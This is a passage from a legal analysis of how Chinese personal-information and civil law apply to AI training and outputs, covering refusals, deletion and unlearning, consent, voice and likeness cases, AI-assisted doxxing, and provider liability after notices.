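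| 46 | A right to have errors corrected and gaps filled | Correct a wrong entry in a dataset |
| 47 | A right to deletion on listed grounds | Remove one's details after a refusal |
| 48 | A right to have the handler explain its processing rules | Ask how the developer selects and filters data |
| 49 | Rights for close relatives of someone who has died, for their own lawful interests | Ask for the deletion of a late husband's posts |
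| 50 | A duty to provide a convenient channel and give reasons for rejecting a request, and a right to sue | Go to court after a rejection |

The right to consult looks the most useful, since its exceptions cover official secrecy and state bodies' duties but do not mention trade secrets. However, it is awkward to apply to a training set. A search for a common name also returns other people's details, which the developer must not hand over. To tell people with the same name apart, the developer has to ask for more personal information. Even a search for a rare name misses posts under a nickname. Developers could reduce these problems by letting people search by web address.

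Wang proposes that developers disclose their training data once a product is on the market, so that people can intervene. A list of source websites would be less of a burden than a list of individuals and would at least tell a blogger where to send a refusal. Xinhua's *AI时代，数据使用如何“知情同意”* (2026) reports that Singapore's privacy regulator issued guidelines in July 2026 for companies that want to train on their own customers' data. The guidelines call for an AI-specific notice that includes how to refuse, and suggest that social networks use pop-ups and emails as well as a privacy policy. Such notices work where the company has the person's contact details, which a scraper usually lacks.

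### When deletion is technically difficult

Article 47 requires a handler to delete information, without waiting for a request, in these cases:

- it has achieved its purpose, cannot achieve it, or no longer needs the information for it;
- it has stopped offering the product or service, or the retention period has ended;
- the individual has withdrawn consent;
- the processing breaches the law or an agreement;
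- another law or regulation requires deletion.

When a developer scrapes someone's public posts, that person has given no consent to withdraw, so the breach ground fits better. Once the person refuses, the exemption no longer applies, and keeping the posts is unlawful from then on unless the developer has another lawful ground. The refusal probably doesn't make the earlier collection unlawful. Under Article 15 of the PIPL, withdrawing consent doesn't make earlier processing unlawful. The article doesn't mention refusals, but there is little reason to treat a developer more harshly when it never needed consent.

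If deletion is technically hard to achieve, Article 47 requires the handler to stop all processing except storage and necessary security measures. This suits a backup archive, which a company can lock away, better than a model that the company keeps using. Zhi Zhenfeng, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, told a forum in September 2026 that a model may reproduce personal information even after its developer has removed the original training data. He described this as an obstacle to the right to deletion, according to 中国青年报's *当AI吞下海量个人数据 隐私保护遇上新考题* (2026). Shao Hua, a security director at the video company Kuaishou, said at the same event that a company can control access to a database through permissions, but that it is hard to predict where information will appear once a model has absorbed it.

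How Article 47 applies depends on whether the model itself contains personal information. If it does, and every use of the model processes that information, a literal reading would require a company to shut down a service with millions of users because one person objected. If the model contains only statistical patterns, the article doesn't apply, even if the model can output someone's telephone number. A court could avoid both of these unattractive results by requiring the developer to stop using the person's details wherever it can isolate them, which means in its datasets, in future training and in answers about that person. Article 3 of the Opinions gives this approach some support, because it directs judges assessing fault to consider what measures the parties took to prevent harm and what was technically possible.

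### What models retain, and whether they can unlearn it

Models memorise some personal details word for word. 南方都市报 reports that researchers used particular queries to extract hundreds of real names, telephone numbers and email addresses from ChatGPT. Models do not reproduce most of their training data this way, but a developer cannot easily tell in advance whose details a model will reproduce.

In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information in Language Model Training* (2025), Jaydeep Borkar, Matthew Jagielski, Katherine Lee and colleagues trained models on versions of a dataset with different people's details added or removed, then checked which details they could extract. Adding some people's information made the models memorise up to about 7.5 times as much of other people's. Some details that had seemed safe became extractable later in training, after the model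 had trained on similar ones, and this accounted for up to a third of the memorisation in their tests. Removing one group's details could also cause the model to memorise someone else's. A developer who honours one person's refusal by retraining may therefore expose another person who never complained.

Retraining a large model for each refusal would be far too expensive. A cheaper alternative is "unlearning", in which the developer adjusts the trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. Zhiwei Zhang, Fali Wang, Xiaomin Li and colleagues (2025) tested how well this lasts in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*. They applied several unlearning methods to models that had learned news articles and books, then compressed the models by rounding their internal numbers, a routine way of making them cheaper to run. When the unlearning method was designed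 to preserve a model's other abilities, the model kept on average 21% of the material it was supposed to forget before compression, and 83% after compression to four bits per number. The unlearning had changed the numbers so slightly that rounding undid most of it.

Deliberate attempts to recover the material also work. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025), Zora Che, Stephen Casper, Robert Kirk and colleagues reversed leading unlearning methods with no more than 16 steps of further training, a trivial amount. They studied hazardous knowledge rather than personal data, and a single person's address might be easier to remove than a whole field of science. Still, both results suggest that unlearning often hides information rather than erasing it. A developer that tells a court it has "deleted" someone from a model should expect questions about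 how it tested that.

### One refusal at four points in time

Suppose a translator's website has her CV, her email address and a diary of her working life, and she writes to a developer to refuse.

If her message arrives before the developer has collected anything, compliance is simple. The developer adds her web address to an exclusion list and checks its own crawls and any dataset it buys against the list. Honouring the refusal still involves a little processing, because the developer has to keep enough information to recognise her site. Copies of her diary on other websites are harder to catch, but searching for distinctive passages would find many of them.

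If the developer has collected the pages but not yet trained on them, it should delete them from the raw data, the cleaned version and any files it has prepared for training. To do this, it must have recorded which web page each piece of text came from. After training, removal can no longer be both easy and complete. A developer that trains on the diary anyway loses the protection of Article 6 for that use, and a judge is unlikely to have much sympathy if it later argues that deletion is technically difficult.

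After training, the developer can still delete her pages from its datasets so that they aren't used to train the next model. For the current model, it can block answers that reveal her details, or try unlearning and then test the compressed version that customers use. Blocking a name can also disrupt answers about other people. In late 2024, ChatGPT users found that responses broke off whenever they were about to include "David Mayer", a name that many people share. Filtering for her name together with her email address would be more precise. If she first refused only after training, the original training was probably lawful, and any dispute would be about what the developer did after she refused. She can also complain about particular outputs under Article 7, whether or not she refused training.

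The translator is worst off if the developer has released the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, for anyone to download. The developer can post a corrected version on its own page and ask known users to switch, but it cannot recall the copies. Its output filters don't come with the weights, and Che and colleagues' result suggests that a downloader could undo any unlearning. A company that runs its own copy decides how to use it and may itself be a handler, so the translator would have to find that company and refuse again.

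The Opinions allow courts to excuse developers who give away open-source AI code and explain its functions and risks. 安 reports that the drafters' reasons were that these developers earn nothing from the licence and have little control over later users. But the rule is in the part on intellectual property and refers to code modules, so it probably does not cover weights that can reproduce someone's diary. It would also be odd if a developer could escape a refusal it had already received by publishing the model.

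## When does an AI company need consent?

A company needs consent to use personal information when none of the other grounds in Article 13 of the PIPL applies. For AI developers, this requirement mostly concerns what users type or upload, and datasets from other companies. Sensitive information, such as medical records, usually needs separate consent. Article 4 of the Opinions also requires consent for recognisable digital copies of a person's face or voice.

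### Data outside the public-information exemption

Conversations with a chatbot are not public, so a provider can't train on them under the exemption for public data. Files that users upload aren't public either, and they often contain information about other people. If a landlord uploads a tenant's bank statements, the landlord can't consent on the tenant's behalf, and the provider has no practical way of asking the tenant. Unless the provider can reliably remove third parties' details, it is safer to keep uploads out of training.

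Consent rules also apply when a company buys a dataset. Under Article 23 of the PIPL, a handler that gives personal information to another handler must get the individuals' separate consent and tell them who the recipient is, how to contact it, what information it will receive, and what it will do with that information. The recipient must stay within the purposes the individuals agreed to. If patients let a clinic share their records with an insurer to settle claims, the insurer needs new consent before it trains a model on those records. A supplier's warranty may help the buyer recover its losses, but it can't replace the individuals' consent.

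Companies in the same group still need consent to share user data with each other. In a dispute over a mobile reading app, one of its *Top Ten Typical Cases in Five Categories*, the Beijing Internet Court required effective consent for sharing user data between related products. Under Article 22, the new owner in a merger can receive the acquired company's data, but it needs new consent to use the data for a different purpose.

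Article 21 treats contractors differently. A bank can have a cloud company run its customer-service chatbot without asking customers for separate consent, because the cloud company works on the bank's instructions. But the cloud company may not process the data for purposes outside its agreement with the bank. If it uses the customers' messages to improve its own models, it is pursuing its own purpose and looks much more like a recipient under Article 23.

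A company that sells scraped public profiles can argue that it doesn't need consent, because providing information to others counts as processing and so the exemption for public information can cover a sale. That argument fails for leaked or stolen records, and Article 10 separately forbids illegal trade in personal information. A company also needs separate consent to use footage from cameras in public places, because Article 26 otherwise restricts its use to public security.

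### What makes consent valid

Article 14 of the *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021) requires consent to be "voluntary, explicit, and fully informed", in the National People's Congress' official English text. The handler must first give the notice required by Article 17, which must be prominent, use plain language, and include how long the handler will keep the information. A chatbot provider that mentions only "improving our services" has not clearly told users that their conversations will train its next model.

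Consent also covers only the purpose, method and type of information that the individual agreed to. If callers agreed to be recorded so that a company could handle complaints, the company needs new consent to train a voice assistant on the recordings. Article 15 requires companies to give people a convenient way to withdraw consent. Article 16 forbids a company to refuse service because someone withholds or withdraws consent, unless the company needs the information to provide the service.

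On 28 August 2025, the SPC released Guiding Case No. 265, which concerns forced consent. Courts are supposed to follow guiding cases in similar disputes, so guiding cases carry more weight than typical cases. According to China Daily's *SPC emphasizes need to protect personal information* (2025), the operator of two English-learning apps collected two phone numbers from a man named Luo at an offline event. In January 2021, it used them to open accounts for him and sent him text messages. When Luo logged in to see what had happened, he had to enter details such as his occupation and level of English. He could not skip the questions or decline, and nothing on the screen asked for his consent.

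The company argued that it needed the answers to recommend suitable courses and that Luo had supplied them voluntarily. The Beijing Internet Court rejected both arguments in August 2022. It held that the company had never obtained Luo's consent, and that ticking a consent box would have made no difference because a user who must either answer or give up the app does not answer freely. The court ordered the company to give Luo a copy of his information, delete it, stop the infringement, apologise and pay him 2,900 yuan (about $407).

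An AI provider that makes users accept training before they can log in would face the same objection. The case is less helpful on chatbots that train on conversations by default but let users switch this off, as several Chinese apps do. Those users have a choice, so their consent is not forced. But Article 14 also requires explicit consent, and someone who has never opened the settings menu has not explicitly agreed to anything. Providers can reply that official guidance on making the switch easy to find seems to accept an opt-out. A court could take that guidance into account, as the Beijing court did with industry standards in Luo's case, but it doesn't override the statute. A provider can avoid this dispute by asking each user once and making "no" as easy to choose as "yes".

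### Why a contract rarely covers training

The contract ground easily covers reading a user's question in order to answer it. Training a future model on the question is another matter.

The test in Guiding Case 265 is whether the service's core functions would stop working without the information, according to China Justice Observer's *China's Top Court Defines Legal Boundaries for Data Rights* (2026). The Beijing court began with a regulation that lists the information different types of app need. For learning apps, this was only the user's phone number. The court then looked at the product, whose basic function was to provide online lessons. Personalised recommendations were an optional improvement that Luo had not chosen. The company could not make them necessary by offering only a version of the app that included them.

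A chatbot can answer a user's question without a later model being trained on it, so training fails this test in most cases. The learning company tried to justify its data collection by the way it had designed its business, and lost. A provider would be making a similar argument if it said that users expect the service to improve, or that a free service depends on their data. If a clause in the terms of service were enough to make training "necessary", companies could avoid the consent requirement by adding one.

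The SPC paired Luo's case with one that had the opposite outcome. In Guiding Case 266, a man named Huang sued a company that had checked his credit information for a "pay-after-use" service. Xu (2025), in *A New Breakthrough*, explains that the court considered the check necessary because the company had to decide whether to advance the money. The company had also collected the information in the least intrusive way. CMS's *China's Supreme Court releases six Guiding Cases on data rights* adds that the company had displayed its notice in bold, coloured text. The company needed Huang's information to provide the service to him, whereas training on a user's conversation mainly benefits the company and its future customers.

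In a Guangzhou case, the court required separate consent for one use of a customer's data but not for another. Hunton's *The First Case in China on Personal Information Protection* describes how a customer sued a hotel group registered in France after booking through its website. According to the Shenzhen Justice Bureau's summary, the Guangzhou Internet Court accepted that sending the customer's details abroad was necessary for the booking and did not need separate consent, but it found that sending them to a company in the United States and Ireland for marketing did need it. The customer had ticked a box accepting the hotel's data protection charter, but the court did not accept this as separate consent for marketing, as Chambers' *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* also reports. The case did not concern AI, but training is a secondary use of data, much as marketing is.

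Training can be necessary if the customer ordered it. A novelist might pay a company to adapt a model to her own drafts so that it imitates her style. The company can't do that without training on the drafts. It would still need another legal ground to use the drafts in a model for everyone else.

### Sensitive information and children

Article 28 covers information that could easily harm a person's dignity, safety or property if someone leaked or misused it. Its non-exhaustive list includes biometric features, religious beliefs, specially designated status, medical and health information, financial accounts and location tracking, as well as all personal information about children under 14.

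A handler may process sensitive personal information only if it has a specific purpose, a real need and strict protections in place. In *Translation*, Creemers and Webster's (2021) English version of the PIPL, Article 29 requires separate consent, or written consent where another law or regulation demands it. Article 30 requires the handler to tell individuals why it needs the information and how the processing will affect them. For children under 14, Article 31 requires a parent's or guardian's consent and dedicated processing rules.

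If the provider of a health chatbot wants to train on users' descriptions of their symptoms, a single click to accept the terms of service would not be enough. The provider should ask separately for consent to train on health information, explain why it needs the information and what the risks are, and let users who refuse keep using the chatbot. This is harder for providers of general chatbots because people mention illnesses, debts and faith in conversations about something else. A provider can't ask for separate consent before it knows what a message contains, but it can screen conversations before training and remove those with sensitive details.

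A 12-year-old's question about fractions is sensitive information if the child is identifiable, even though the same question from an adult would be harmless. The provider may not know that a user is a child, and checking everyone's age means collecting more personal information. Article 31 does not specify how sure a provider must be of a user's age. The provider of a homework app should expect young users, so it should exclude their conversations from training unless it has a parent's consent. Companion-style chatbots must also follow separate rules that regulators issued in 2026.

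### When sensitive information is already public

The PIPL is unclear on whether a developer needs separate consent for sensitive information that is lawfully public. Article 29 requires separate consent for sensitive information and contains no exception. One reading is that this requirement applies even to public information, because it is a special rule for the riskiest kinds of data.

The other reading relies on the last paragraph of Article 13, under which a handler doesn't need the consent required elsewhere in the PIPL if one of the non-consent grounds applies. Lawfully public information is one of those grounds. Separate consent is a form of consent, so the exception should cover it. The Guangzhou ruling supports this reading by analogy. The PIPL also requires separate consent for sending personal information abroad, and the court decided that the hotel didn't need it where the contract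 ground applied.

The Opinions also suggest that sensitive information does not always need separate consent. If it did, a judge would have little reason to weigh its sensitivity under Article 6. The stricter reading would also have odd results. A developer would need an abbot's separate consent to train on a temple website that reveals the abbot's religion, and a politician's separate consent to train on newspaper reports about the politician's illness.

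The second reading therefore seems better, but it still limits what developers can do. The PIPL defines sensitive information by how easily it can cause harm, so processing it will often have the significant impact that triggers Article 27's consent requirement. That consent would have to be separate. Article 28's requirements of a specific purpose, real need and strict protection also still apply, because they are not rules about consent. A developer could reasonably keep a news report about a minister's surgery in its training data, but it would be unwise to keep a scraped collection of patients' scans, or photographs of a seven-year-old that her parents posted.

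### Faces, voices and the dead under Article 4

Under Article 4 of the Opinions, anyone who uses AI to turn a person's name or likeness into a recognisable digital figure, and who uses and publishes that figure, needs the person's consent unless a statute provides otherwise. The rule also covers training AI on a person's voice to produce synthetic speech that imitates their timbre, intonation and pronunciation style and that listeners can recognise as theirs. Making such a copy behave badly or tell lies also violates the right to reputation if it lowers people's opinion of the person copied or of someone else.

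These claims rest on personality rights in the Civil Code, which differ from rights in personal information. 现代快报 (2026) quotes the lawyer Mi Saijun on Article 1023 of the Code, which extends the rules protecting likeness to voices. Mi adds that labelling a cloned voice "non-commercial" is no defence if the use goes beyond what the law permits.

| | Likeness | Voice | Personal information |
|---|---|---|---|
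| Main rules | Civil Code; Article 4 of the Opinions | Civil Code, Article 1023; Article 4 of the Opinions | PIPL and Civil Code; Article 6 of the Opinions for training |
| Central question | Can people recognise the person in the image? | Can people recognise the person in the synthetic speech? | Did a handler process information about the person without a lawful ground? |
| Training with no recognisable output | Outside Article 4 | Outside Article 4 | Can infringe |
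| Material already public | No express exception | No express exception | No consent needed within a reasonable scope, subject to refusal and significant impact |

A company may therefore have a lawful ground to train on a singer's interviews and still need her consent before it sells a voice that sounds like her. Publishing recordings does not give others permission to clone the speaker, as a case involving a parenting expert named Li shows. A video promoting family education books combined footage of Li's public talks with an AI voice very close to Li's own. The Beijing Internet Court found that the video infringed Li's rights in both likeness and voice. The bookseller had not made the video, but the court held it jointly liable with the promoter it had hired because it should have checked whether Li had agreed. The bookseller had to apologise and compensate Li for losses and legal costs,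 according to National Law Review's *Early Jurisprudence from Beijing on the Intersection of Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

A provider may also be liable for what its users create. In one case, users of a bookkeeping app with AI companions uploaded photographs of a celebrity named He and created a character from them. The Beijing Internet Court held the app's operator liable because the app's rules and algorithms organised and encouraged users to build such characters. The court ordered the operator to apologise publicly and compensate He.

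The protection of the dead is narrower. Close relatives can sue if someone makes or uses a dead person's digital figure without authority in a way that harms the person's name, likeness, reputation or similar interests. Article 994 of the Civil Code gives this claim first to the spouse, children and parents. The Opinions' sentence on the dead does not mention voices, but its list of interests is open, so a court could include them. It also leaves open who may authorise a digital figure. If a widow commissions an avatar of her husband and his son objects, a judge will have to decide whether her permission was enough and whether the avatar harmed the father's interests.

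### The face-swapping case

Liao, a video blogger with a large online following, appears in traditional Chinese costume. A company took Liao's videos, replaced the face with someone else's and put the results in an app as templates. Paying users could insert their own faces. The templates kept Liao's make-up, hairstyle, clothes, movements, lighting and camera cuts. Liao sued over likeness and personal information.

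The Beijing Internet Court rejected Liao's likeness claim because viewers would recognise someone else in the templates, and hairstyles and costumes can be separated from a particular person. The company had not mocked or defaced Liao's image either. But Liao won on personal information. To make the templates, the company had collected videos showing Liao's face, and an algorithm had blended some of Liao's facial features and expressions with those in a new photograph. The court considered this to be collecting, using and analysing personal information without Liao's consent. The company argued unsuccessfully that another firm had supplied the face-swapping technology. The company had to apologise in writing and compensate Liao for emotional distress.

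A company can infringe a person's rights when it processes their data, whether or not anyone could identify that person in the result. For example, a developer needs a lawful ground for training a model on people's faces, even if the model never reproduces any of them.

Liao had presumably posted the videos publicly, but the court's published summary does not discuss the exemption for public information. The company might well have lost on that point too, since few bloggers expect an app to sell their videos as templates. A developer that trained a general video model on the same clips would be using them differently, and Article 6 now gives it an argument that this company did not have. The ruling is also a local court's typical case, and the SPC has not adopted it, although it did adopt the voice case.

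### The voice case

Yin, a voice actor, found that works using her voice were circulating on several well-known apps, and traced them to a text-to-speech product. She had made recordings for a media company, which owned the copyright in them and gave the audio to a software company. The software company built the product from just one of her recordings and sold it through a cloud platform. Another company bought it through a reseller and offered the voice on its own platform. Yin sued all five businesses.

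In April 2024 the Beijing Internet Court ruled in Yin's favour, in what Xinhua calls the country's first AI voice infringement case. The court held that a synthetic voice is recognisable if the general public, or people in the relevant field, can connect it with a particular person by its timbre, intonation and pronunciation. Owning the copyright in Yin's recordings did not entitle the media company to let others turn her voice into an AI product. The media company and the software company had to compensate her for economic loss. The other three defendants were not at fault and owed no damages, but one of them, which offered the voice on its platform, had to apologise in writing. The software company also had to apologise in writing.

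Companies with archives of dubbing, audiobooks or advertisements should therefore check what the speakers agreed to. A contract that transfers all rights in a recording may not include permission to clone the voice.

A court in Chengdu took a much narrower view in December 2024. Another voice actor claimed that an app's "Meng Shuai" voice copied his, and submitted reports that put the similarity between 88% and 95%. The defendant submitted reports that put it at about 65%, and said it had trained its model on both open-source and licensed voices. Marks & Clerk's *New Ruling on Non-Infringement of Personality Rights by AI Voice* reports that the judges listened to samples and dismissed the claim because the general public would not associate the voice with the actor. They also expected him to tolerate a reasonable degree of similarity, and did not require the defendant to disclose its training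 data.

Under the Chengdu test, few people other than celebrities could protect their voices. Yin's case probably has more influence now. The SPC named it a typical case on 26 May 2025, according to Schwegman Lundberg & Woessner's *China's Supreme People's Court Designates Generative AI Case as Typical*, and Article 4 uses the same three features of a voice. But Article 4 does not specify who must be able to recognise the speaker, so a court could still require that the general public be able to do so.

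Neither case settles what happens when a company trains on thousands of speakers. The software company in Yin's case had used only her voice, so the connection to her was easy to establish. If a model blends many voices into one that nobody recognises, Article 4 does not apply, and the speakers must rely on their personal information rights. If the blended voice sounds like a particular person, that person may have a claim under Article 4, but only if the company used their voice in training.

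## When is a deployed AI system's use of personal data unlawful?

It is unlawful to use AI to uncover a particular person's private life for the sake of prying, even if all the information used was public. When a chatbot invents or reveals something harmful about a person, the provider normally becomes liable if it fails to act promptly after that person notifies it. Courts can issue an injunction earlier if waiting would cause irreparable harm. A business that uses an algorithm to offer customers different prices for the same thing is liable for the resulting harm if it can't justify the difference.

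### Prying into one person's life

Article 5 of the Opinions targets "opening the box" (开盒), the Chinese internet term for a form of doxxing in which someone digs up a stranger's identity and private details and often posts them online. Suppose a nurse reviews restaurants under a nickname, and one of her photographs shows the view from her kitchen. She uses the same nickname on a second-hand marketplace, where she lists her phone number, and on a running app, where most of her routes start at the same gate. Anyone can see all of this. A restaurant owner who resents a bad review gives this information to an AI agent, which works out her name, her building and the hours when she is usually out.

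Under Article 5, the owner has violated her right to privacy if he meets two conditions. He must have used AI to track or analyse public information about a specific person in order to pry. He must also have obtained private information, leaked or published it, or used what he found to disturb her private life. Any one of these is enough, so she can have a claim once he obtains private information, even if he never posts her address or appears at her door.

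The harm comes from combining details that the nurse chose to share. Together, the view, phone number and running route let strangers work out where she lives and when her flat is empty, which she didn't choose to reveal. People could piece such things together before AI. Article 5 also mentions the "human flesh search" (人肉搜索), an older expression for crowds of internet users doing this by hand. An AI agent can do it without a crowd and may take only minutes.

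A developer may lawfully have trained a language model on the same restaurant reviews, because it processed them along with millions of other pages to make the model work, not to find out anything about the nurse. Article 5 accordingly requires courts to find a violation, while Article 6 starts with a presumption in the developer's favour. Both articles can apply to the same data at different stages. The developer's permission to train doesn't extend to a user who later asks the model where the nurse lives.

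The purpose of prying is probably the hardest element to apply. A journalist who uses public photographs to trace an official's undeclared flats also wants to discover something hidden, but Article 999 of the Civil Code allows reasonable use of personal information for reporting in the public interest. An employer that has an AI agent check applicants' social media would argue that it was assessing them, not prying. A court could look at what the employer asked the agent to find, since confirming that a candidate has the degree she claims is very different from finding out whether she is pregnant.

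Even without such a purpose, a company must stay within a reasonable scope under Article 27 of the PIPL. But the PIPL doesn't apply to an individual who handles information for personal or family affairs, so a jealous husband might argue that it doesn't cover him. The Civil Code's right to privacy has no such exemption, so Article 5 may matter most in claims against individuals.

The second half of the article covers using AI to film, peep at or eavesdrop on someone's private spaces and activities, except where a statute provides otherwise or the person has expressly agreed. The rule on public traces has neither exception, presumably because people rarely agree to prying.

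The company behind a general-purpose agent usually lacks the purpose that Article 5 requires. A business that sells home addresses to anyone who uploads a photograph of a stranger is in a weaker position, because its product is designed for prying. Victims can also use the notice procedure in Article 7 if a service keeps generating private details about them.

### Notifying the provider about an output

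Suppose a client asks a chatbot about Chen, an accountant. The chatbot falsely says that a court convicted her of embezzlement. It also says that she takes medication for bipolar disorder, which is true, but she has told only her family. The first statement damages her reputation and the second violates her privacy, although nobody intended either harm.

Xu Wei (2026), a legal scholar, argues in *论生成式人工智能服务提供者侵权损害赔偿* that the chatbot has publicly disclosed the diagnosis even though only one client read the answer, because anyone could hold the same conversation and get the same answer. In Xu Wei's view, how often the model has actually given that answer affects only the size of the harm. This reasoning seems right for a service open to the public, and less so for an internal tool with ten users.

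According to Xu Wei, whether a false statement harms someone's reputation depends on whether users believe it. People who understand how models work should be sceptical, but most users don't understand this, and they trust chatbots more as the answers get more accurate. Xu Wei also considers whether the interface warned users. A standard line at the bottom of every screen probably won't make a reader doubt a claim about a named person's criminal record, but a warning beside the claim might.

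Some invented details cause harm even though they are neither defamatory nor secret. If the chatbot gives Chen's work number as a bank's helpline, her reputation won't suffer, but strangers will keep calling her. She should be able to use the same procedure, because Article 7 covers reputation, privacy and other personality interests, and the right to privacy includes peace in one's private life.

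She starts by sending the provider a notice with her real identity and preliminary evidence of the infringement. The obvious evidence is screenshots of the question and answer, preferably several because the chatbot may respond differently next time. For the conviction, she could add a police certificate showing that she has no criminal record. The diagnosis is more awkward because, to explain why the answer violates her privacy, she may have to confirm the diagnosis to a company she has never dealt with.

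The provider must then promptly take necessary measures, such as ceasing to generate the content. If it ignores Chen for two months and the chatbot repeats the conviction to another client, who drops her, the provider is liable for the harm. Article 7 doesn't define "promptly" or "necessary". *最高法为AI划红线，划出创新的确定性* (2026), a commentary in The Beijing News (新京报), raises the question of what standard courts will use for necessary measures and predicts that real cases will answer it. A court would probably give a provider very little time to block a home address, which the provider can recognise at once, and more time to check a disputed accusation.

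Under Article 7, a user is liable for maliciously inducing the model to generate infringing content, for instance by entering infringing prompts, if this harms someone. Asking a question is not enough on its own. A colleague who has a chatbot write a realistic news report about Chen's arrest and sends it to her clients would meet these conditions. Chen would not meet them by typing leading questions to find out what the model generates about her, though the provider might then argue that her questions produced the answer.

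When a user has induced the content, Chen can notify the provider as before, and the provider may have to take measures such as blocking the prompts that produce it. If the provider fails to act promptly, she can sue both the provider and the user under Article 1195 of the Civil Code. That article makes the provider jointly liable with the user only for the additional harm, meaning the harm it would have avoided by acting promptly. For content the model generated without being induced by a user, Article 7 refers only to "the harm caused". There is no user at fault to share the liability, and it is not entirely clear whether the provider is also liable for harm before the notice. It seems more likely that the provider is liable only for harm after the notice, since that is when it failed to act.

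### From "delete" to "stop generating"

Article 1195 was written for platforms that store what other people upload. Sun Haoliang explains in 法治日报 that it didn't fit generative AI without some adaptation, because an infringing answer does not exist on the provider's servers before the model produces it. The victim therefore usually has no link to send, and the provider usually has no page to take down.

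| | A user's post on a platform | A chatbot's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the words | The user | The model, sometimes steered by a user |
| Location before anyone complains | A stored page | None, until the model generates the answer |
| How the victim identifies it | Usually a web address | The content, ideally with the question that produced it |
| Typical measures | Delete the post, block it or disconnect links to it | Stop generating the content, or block the prompts that lead to it |

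The Civil Code requires a notice to include only preliminary evidence and the person's real identity, but copyright regulations have long required a web address, and platforms' complaint forms tend to ask for one. Under Article 7, a provider can't reject Chen's notice for lacking a web address. She still has to describe the problem precisely enough for the provider to find it, which a general complaint that the chatbot lies about her would not do.

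"Stop generating" is harder than deleting a post, because a model can express the same accusation in many ways. A filter that catches "convicted of embezzlement" may miss "served time for stealing from clients". Article 7 doesn't specify whether the provider must guarantee that the claim never reappears. Article 3 takes technical possibility into account, so a provider that tested its filter with varied questions and fixed the failures Chen reported would probably not be liable for one odd answer the filter missed.

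Sometimes the accusation also appears on a web page that Chen can link to. If the chatbot searched the web and repeated a gossip site, Chen should notify the site too, or another chatbot may repeat the accusation. If a user posts the chatbot's answer on social media, the ordinary rule in Article 1195 applies to that platform, and Chen can send it a link to the post.

The SPC has practical reasons for waiting until a notice arrives. 央视新闻 reported Zhou Jiahai as saying that an answer depends on the training data, the model's parameters and the user's prompt. Providers can't foresee everything users will type, and they generate far too much to check each answer in advance. Once notified of a particular problem, they can and should act. 人民法院报 reported that the drafters also thought AI infringement was similar enough to traditional online infringement to justify borrowing the platform rule.

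The comparison with a hosting platform is weak in one respect, because a platform can argue that someone else wrote the post, while nobody else wrote the sentence about Chen's conviction. The provider chose the training data, or at least the model, and decided how readily the system answers questions about private individuals, so it is more responsible for the output than a platform is for a stranger's post. But it had no more reason than a platform to know that this particular sentence was false, and Article 7 gives more weight to knowledge than to authorship.

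It also leaves the provider to judge the complaint largely alone. When a platform receives a notice about a post, the Civil Code requires it to forward the notice to the user who posted it, who can reply with evidence that the post was lawful. An unprompted chatbot answer has no author who can reply. A businessman with a real fraud conviction could demand that a chatbot stop mentioning it, and the provider has good reason to comply, because it risks liability if it refuses and very little if it agrees. Article 1195 makes people liable for damage from wrongful notices, but users who get an incomplete answer will rarely know that anything is missing.

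### Obvious infringement without a notice

A provider may have to act on a user's infringement before it receives a complaint. The SPC's adjudication committee did not rule out using Article 1197 of the Civil Code, which makes a provider jointly liable for a user's infringement that it knew or should have known about. Lawyers call this the "red flag" rule because it applies when an infringement is conspicuous. The Opinions have no article on it, but 人民法院报 reports that members of the drafting group addressed it in their published commentary.

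The rule clearly suits an app that offers to "undress" photographs, because its operator knows what users are doing without a complaint from each victim. It also suits a provider that has received 50 complaints about one prompt circulating online and waits for another victim to complain before acting. The Beijing Internet Court used similar reasoning in the case of the bookkeeping app with AI companions.

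Article 1197 is harder to apply to an unprompted hallucination, because it concerns infringement by a *user*, and the client who asked an innocent question about Chen infringed nothing. A judge could apply the article by analogy, as the SPC has done with Article 1195. A claimant could also rely on the general rule of fault in Article 3. If a provider's own tests before launch showed that the model often generated false criminal records for people with common names, and the provider released it unchanged, the claimant can argue that the provider was at fault long before any notice. The wording of Article 7 does not exclude this argument, since it makes a provider liable for ignoring a notice without limiting liability to that case. But the article opens with an instruction that courts be cautious about holding providers liable, so the claimant will need good evidence.

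"Should have known" probably covers patterns that a careful provider would notice, such as identity card numbers appearing in answers, but rarely a single false sentence about an unknown accountant. It can't require a provider to check every answer, because that would bring back the duty that Zhou rejected.

### People who never learn about the output

Chen learned of the chatbot's answer only because her client told her. Another client might have believed it and hired someone else without telling her. A chatbot's answer appears on one person's screen and leaves no public trace, unlike a false newspaper article, which its subject can find. If Chen tests the chatbot herself, it may well give her a different answer. People can't send a notice about an output they don't know about, so Article 7 is much weaker for chatbots than Article 1195 is for websites.

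Online shopping offers some evidence of how much complaints miss. *伪造名人肖像、虚假带货泛滥，电商AI仿冒黑灰产狂飙* (每日经济新闻, 2026) gives figures from the shopping arm of Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister app, on accounts that impersonate popular presenters, many of them with AI. By June 2026 the company had dealt with 12,000 such accounts after the fact. A new tool that looks for impersonators in advance had blocked 92,000, while still on trial with just over 180 leading presenters. The tool also blocked about 260,000 pieces of infringing content, but that was almost exactly as many as the company had handled after the fact.

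The company reported these numbers itself, and fake sales accounts are easier to find than false sentences in private conversations. The tool also relies on presenters to supply their names, faces and lists of authorised accounts. A chatbot provider could offer something similar, and a famous singer would sign up. But Chen would have to know she needed it, and she would have to give a company her personal details to stop it from using them.

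If providers had a duty to check everything, they would need reliable records on every accountant in China to know whether "Chen was convicted of embezzlement" is true, and holding those records would be a serious privacy problem. It would be easier to refuse all questions about living people, but that would block useful questions about officials and company directors. Measures that require no knowledge of the individual are more realistic. For example, a provider can make its model decline to mention criminal records or illnesses of people who aren't public figures unless it has a source it can show to the user. Under Article 3, courts consider preventive measures when assessing fault, so providers have some legal incentive to do this.

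Another gap is that blocking an answer doesn't correct it for people, such as clients, who have already read it. Xu Wei suggests that providers send a correction to the users who saw the infringing content, or publish one on a dedicated page. The first option is much better because the provider may be able to use its logs to identify exactly who received the answer, but searching users' conversations for it also intrudes on their privacy.

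Article 7 works reasonably well for people who are prominent enough to check what chatbots generate about them, or who have friends who will tell them. Most other people's protection depends mainly on what providers do before anyone complains. The notice rule itself gives providers little reason to do more in advance, so much depends on whether courts are willing to use Articles 3 and 1197.

### Injunctions

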